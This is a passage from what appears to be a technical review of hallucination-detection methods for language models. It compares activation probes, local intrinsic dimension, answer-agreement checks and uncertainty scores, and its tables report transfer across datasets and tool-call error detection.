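Summaries are also hard for methods that use labels. For every observer, the observer probe's AUROC was lower on summaries (0.770 to 0.838) than on question answering or on turning structured data into text. None of the 16 detectors in Li and colleagues' benchmark exceeded 0.70 on summaries.

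In a tool call, a model runs a function such as a loan calculator, and it can choose the wrong function or supply the wrong numbers. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained probes on 2,411 calls per model. They used final-layer activations from the function's name, its arguments and the closing bracket, and counted a call as wrong if it didn't match the reference call. The simplest baselines prompt the model three times and check whether the calls agree.

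| Model | Probe, accuracy | Agreement of three calls, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.74 | 0.94 |

The precision and recall that Healy and colleagues give for the agreement methods imply that about 24% of Llama's calls and 11% of Qwen's were wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would then have an accuracy of 0.76 on Llama and 0.89 on Qwen. If the probe and the agreement methods were tested on the same calls, the probe did worse than this on both models. Accuracy is a poor measure here, and the final layer may have been a poor choice for the probe. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on tool calls with the same Llama model. The success of the agreement check, which needs no labels, activations or reference set, is probably more relevant to LID.

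Researchers have also used local dimension to detect faulty outputs of image generators, but it's a different quantity there. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* reports AUROC values between 0.57 and 0.66 for detecting errors such as a hand with too many fingers. For an image generator, the local dimension is usually the number of independent ways to change an image slightly while keeping it plausible to the model. It describes the image itself, so researchers can estimate it from the generator without comparing the image with other outputs. Text has no counterpart because words can't change by tiny amounts. The language-model version instead describes how the activations of other answers are arranged around one answer. A high dimension in both cases therefore doesn't mean that the errors have a common cause, and the diffusion result adds little support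 for the detector on text.

### Trained probes on new datasets

Probes usually degrade more than LID when the dataset changes, because they learn from labelled answers to one kind of question. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They also trained probes on three datasets together and tested them on a held-out dataset. The last two columns give the average AUROC over the three new datasets.

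| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on others | Joint training, tested on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
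| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other datasets. Joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models but hardly helped the GPT-2 models. Cho and colleagues point out that all their models below a billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned, so they can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference.

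The exact size of the loss is uncertain because a more detailed table in the same paper gives higher values for what appears to be the same test. For Qwen2-1.5B, they average 0.647 instead of 0.532.

Each dataset contains a usable signal. New probes trained on SciQ, FEVER or CommonsenseQA mostly did well on their own dataset, so Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction separating correct from wrong answers differs between datasets. The most extreme case is HaluEval, where TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached at least 0.98. The two directions were almost perpendicular. That alone would give an AUROC near 0.5, so something else must have reversed the ranking, possibly the wording of HaluEval's ready-made wrong answers.

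Reducing the dimension of the activations before training the probe helped a little. With Qwen2-7B, a probe on all 3,584 activation dimensions scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA, while a probe on five directions chosen for their relation to the labels scored 0.64 and 0.61. The full probe had presumably learned features specific to TruthfulQA.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found the same limits with a simpler method that needs 50 labelled questions. For each question, they subtract the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the correct answer, then average these differences across questions to get a direction. To choose between answers to a new question, they pick the one whose activation lies farthest along this direction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the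 answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. In every row but the last, they computed the direction from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test questions | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +24.3 | +20.3 | +6.3 |
| MMLU, biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU, chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU, world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
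| HellaSwag | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, with its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction mostly helped on MMLU's exam questions, even in history. It helped much less on TruthfulQA than a direction from TruthfulQA did, and it made results worse on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural continuation of a text. Armstrong and colleagues measured the cosine between directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In five models, the cosine never exceeded 0.31 and was usually below 0.17. They argue that models represent factual correctness, plausibility and truthfulness separately.

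Differences in format could produce some of the same pattern. Using the science direction to choose among five free-form answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's first choice. Always picking the best of the five would have given 46.7%. The researchers attribute the failure to format, because the answers in the calibration questions were short and the generated ones varied in length. LID avoids part of this problem because it doesn't learn a direction, but it also reads the last token, so changes in format could still affect it.

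Transfer seems to work best when the definition of an error stays the same. Rathmayr and colleagues applied their RAGTruth probes to HaluEval without retraining and got AUROC values of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth has no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so the same explanation doesn't apply to them. Transfer seems to be worse when the definitions differ. Probes trained on up to 428,619 question-answering examples without passages, labelled by word overlap, scored only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for probes trained on its 15,090 responses. The two sets of probes also differed in layer, numerical precision and number of dimensions, but a gap of 0.08 to 0.21 remains when the number of dimensions is the same. An answer can be true without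 being supported by the passage, so a probe trained to detect false answers isn't necessarily good at detecting unsupported ones.

Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, reports the same difficulty with a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer. The probe didn't generalise between TruthfulQA, HaluEval and ReFact, a benchmark of texts with hidden false facts. Training on one benchmark and then another reduced the drop in performance in some cases but not consistently.

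Comparing these results with LID's average loss of 0.011 with mismatched neighbours overstates how well LID transfers. The LID figure comes from the 2024 set-up, where the detector worked, and Yin and colleagues didn't move their own probe between datasets, so there is no figure for a probe under the same conditions. On newer models, LID has had little signal to lose. Without labels for a new domain, a probe trained elsewhere may well be no better than LID, since 0.39 to 0.66 is hardly distinguishable from the LID scores in the same paper. With Qwen2-7B, however, the class-average rule overtook LID with only ten labels.

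### Uncertainty-based detectors on new tasks

Entropy and P(True) are not fitted to a dataset, so they have no weights or reference sets to transfer. But the link between uncertainty and error varies. P(True), for example, worked well on ordinary questions but failed on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues saw a similar failure with answer probabilities, where the most probable answer was correct on only 29% to 40% of TruthfulQA questions across five models. Using a direction derived from 50 TruthfulQA examples raised accuracy to between 72% and 81%.

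The accuracy of a model's own verdict also depends on the model and the prompt. Rathmayr and colleagues asked each of four observer models whether any part of a response was unsupported and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. AUROC rose with size in the Qwen family, from 0.661 for the 3B model to 0.728 for the 14B one, but was 0.418 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is below chance. They used one untuned prompt for all four and suspect that it didn't suit Llama. The smallest Qwen model almost never answered "Yes", so a threshold of 0.5 caught very few errors even though its scores ranked responses better than chance. Anyone who switches models would therefore have to check the prompt, the direction of the score and the threshold on labelled answers, and the same applies to LID.
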